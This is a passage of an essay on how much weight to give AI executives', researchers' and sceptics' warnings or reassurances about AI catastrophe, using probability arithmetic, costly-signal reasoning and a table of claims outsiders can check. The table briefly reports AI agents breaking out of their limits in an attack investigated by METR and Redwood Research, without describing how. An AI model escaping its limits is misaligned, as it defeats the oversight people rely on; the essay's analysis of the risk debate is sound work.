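A speaker's motive to warn can at most cancel a warning's value as evidence of danger. A warning from the most cynical salesman in the first row should leave your belief in the danger unchanged. A warning counts against the danger only if the speaker is more likely to give it when there is no danger, as in the last row. A company might behave like that if its lawyers silenced it about real dangers while its marketing department publicised imaginary ones. A critic who thinks a company does this needs evidence beyond the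 fact that it profits from alarm.

The first row is probably too harsh on AI executives in general, since several who stood to profit just as much didn't warn of extinction. The second row seems more accurate for someone like Amodei, which would make his word weak evidence.

The same calculation explains why a warning seldom settles an argument between two people, even when they agree completely about the speaker's honesty. A warning from someone who loses by giving it multiplies the listener's odds by six, whatever they were before. A listener who began at 50% should now be at about 86%, while one who began at 0.1% should still be below 1%.

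### Counting warners

Several warnings should persuade you more than one does, but only if the warners would not all have made the same mistake. Suppose ten people like the speaker in the second row warn you. If they formed their opinions independently, your belief should rise from 10% to about 86%. If nine of them are repeating the first without checking what he said, it should rise only to 14%, as it would after one warning. If they form two separate circles of five, each repeating a different person, it should rise to 20%.

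People who warn of AI catastrophe rarely just repeat each other. A researcher who hears an argument from a friend may examine it and would sometimes reject a bad one, so his agreement is some evidence. Suppose he would endorse his friend's warning with probability 0.9 if the danger were real and 0.75 if it weren't. If you put the probability of danger at 14% after hearing the friend's warning, his endorsement would raise it to about 17%, compared with 20% if he had reached his opinion alone.

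Swoboda and colleagues point out that many who signed the extinction statement don't have the executives' possible self-interest, which answers the charge that they were all selling something. But that doesn't make them independent, because people with different interests can still share a source. Altman and Coxon had both read Bostrom, so counting all three as separate witnesses counts Bostrom's argument several times.

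Agreement among sceptics can also count for less when they share a circle. Investors who quote each other's essays about Baptists and bootleggers are one example, and ten of them dismissing the danger may be hardly more informative than one.

### What a sacrifice proves

A costly signal is evidence of sincerity because an insincere person would lose more by sending it than a sincere one. Suppose an AI company employee's shares will be worth $10 million in ten years if humanity is still here. A cynic who thinks there is no danger gives up the full $10 million by leaving, while a colleague who puts the chance of extinction before then at 50% gives up an expected $5 million. Resigning without the shares, as Coxon did, is fairly good evidence that someone believes in the danger. Fame or a new job could offset the loss, but few employees could be sure of recovering that much.

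But a sacrifice shows only that someone means what he says. A researcher you are certain is sincere could still be mistaken. If he would believe in the danger with probability 0.6 if it were real and 0.4 if it weren't, his belief should raise your own estimate from 10% to about 14%. Further sacrifices wouldn't raise it more, because you are already certain of his sincerity. The 40% in the table depends on assuming that the speaker is rarely mistaken as well as rarely dishonest.

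Honest experts are often mistaken. Walton cites a 2010 book by David Freedman, who concluded that about two thirds of the findings published in leading medical journals turned out to be wrong. Most of the researchers presumably believed their results. *Expert authority and ad verecundiam arguments* (2010) lists the six questions in Walton's test for expert opinion, and only one is about personal trustworthiness. The others include whether the person is an expert in the relevant field and whether other experts agree. Someone who trains language models for a living knows how quickly they improve but is not obviously an expert on whether governments could contain one. Experts on AI also disagree about extinction, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts it as an error to rely on only some of the authorities when they are divided.

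The public also hears more about employees who resign than about those who stay. If one in a thousand employees at a company of 5,000 would leave in alarm even when there was nothing to fear, five would resign. All five would be sincere, and newspapers would interview them but not the 4,995 who stayed. It would be stronger evidence of danger if AI researchers resigned over safety much more often than, say, engineers at chemical companies, but nobody appears to have made that comparison.

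### Reassurance

People who want AI companies to move faster also have motives, and the same arithmetic applies to them. A listener who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is dangerous should stay at 10% if a speaker would call it safe with probability 0.9 either way. If the speaker would call AI safe with probability 0.9 when it was safe and 0.6 when it was dangerous, the listener should drop to about 7%. The most persuasive reassurance would come from someone who lost by giving it. If that person would call AI safe with probability 0.6 when it was safe and only 0.1 when it was dangerous, the listener should drop below 2%. Eliezer Yudkowsky would be such a person if he announced that he had been wrong about the danger.

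Most of the best-known optimists, including Huang and Andreessen, also have a financial stake in AI. A critic who ignores Amodei's warnings because of his Anthropic shares but accepts Huang's reassurance is judging the two men's motives by different standards.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply to critics who tell them that their work will destroy the world. They published the essay on the website of Mechanize, an AI company, so their word that the work is safe should count for little. But their complaint that stories of doom are unfalsifiable is an argument, and a reader can test it by asking what observation would count against a given prediction of catastrophe. He may well find that some predictions rule out very little. The complaint deserves to be taken as seriously as Omohundro's argument, for the same reason.

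If a reader decides that people who warn of AI catastrophe and people who play it down are both just promoting their interests, he is left with his original estimate of the risk, which need not be zero. Sceptics sometimes write as if the lack of a trustworthy source meant there was no danger. To revise his estimate, the reader needs arguments he can follow and evidence that doesn't depend on either side's honesty.

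### What outsiders can check

More such evidence exists now than in 2019, when people had to rely on OpenAI's account of what the full GPT-2 could do, but it covers some claims about AI much better than others.

| Claim | What outsiders can check | What they must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Leading models can carry out serious cyberattacks | AISI ran its own tests on Mythos Preview | What models can do that no outsider has tested |
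| AI agents have broken out of their limits | METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack on Hugging Face | That companies disclose every such incident |
| The best open-weight models are only months behind | Anyone can download them and compare them with closed models on sale | How good the closed companies' unreleased models are |
| AI is speeding up its own development | How fast the models on sale improve | How much of the research AI does inside the companies |
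| GPT-6.1 Astra was too unreliable to release | Almost nothing, because OpenAI kept the model to itself | OpenAI's account of its internal tests |

Appeals to motive belong in the right-hand column. Someone who still dismisses warnings about hacking as marketing has to find fault with AISI's tests, for instance by pointing out that the simulated network had no defenders. Anthropic's share price is no longer relevant to that claim, but it is relevant when Amodei says how much faster AI is making his own researchers, since the same statement can frighten legislators and impress investors.

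The claims in the middle column also require some trust, since AISI, METR and Redwood Research all relied on the companies for access. Evaluators working inside the companies, as Amodei proposes, could bring more claims into that column, but only if they can publish their findings without permission from the company that pays them.

No test of current models can settle whether a future system will kill everyone. AI company executives know things about unreleased models that the public doesn't, so their testimony about those models could be valuable if honest, but they have no comparable knowledge of how a superintelligence would behave. When Amodei gives odds that AI will destroy humanity, he bases them largely on arguments that others can examine too. His motives are a reason not to take his figure on trust, but a disinterested person's figure would need the same examination.

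### Who should write the rules

Motives bear directly on who should write and enforce the rules for AI. Nobody can check a regulator's decisions in advance, so the public has to judge how he is likely to behave. Andrew Ng writes in The Batch that understanding people's motives helps him predict what they will do. A judge who owns shares in a company shouldn't hear its case, even if nobody has proved that he would rule dishonestly.

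AI companies should still give evidence to legislators, because they know more about their models than anyone else and can explain when a rule won't work. They shouldn't set regulatory thresholds, choose the head of the agency that licenses them, or hire the only people who inspect them. Altman's offer to recommend candidates for a new agency was a bad idea even if all his candidates were excellent. It is also a bad idea for Anthropic to pay its own evaluator if no one else checks the work.

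The same caution applies to companies that would gain from weak rules. Nvidia shouldn't set the pass mark for open-weight models any more than Anthropic should. Safety organisations whose donors own shares in Anthropic can advise an agency if they disclose those holdings, but they shouldn't run it.

Officials who consult experts have preferences of their own. Walton describes a 2013 study in which Haynes and colleagues examined how Australian ministers, their advisers and civil servants chose researchers to consult. These officials looked for competence and integrity, including independence, but also for "commitment to the policy reform agenda". A government that chose its AI advisers this way could exclude everyone with a financial interest and still hear mainly from people who already agreed with it.
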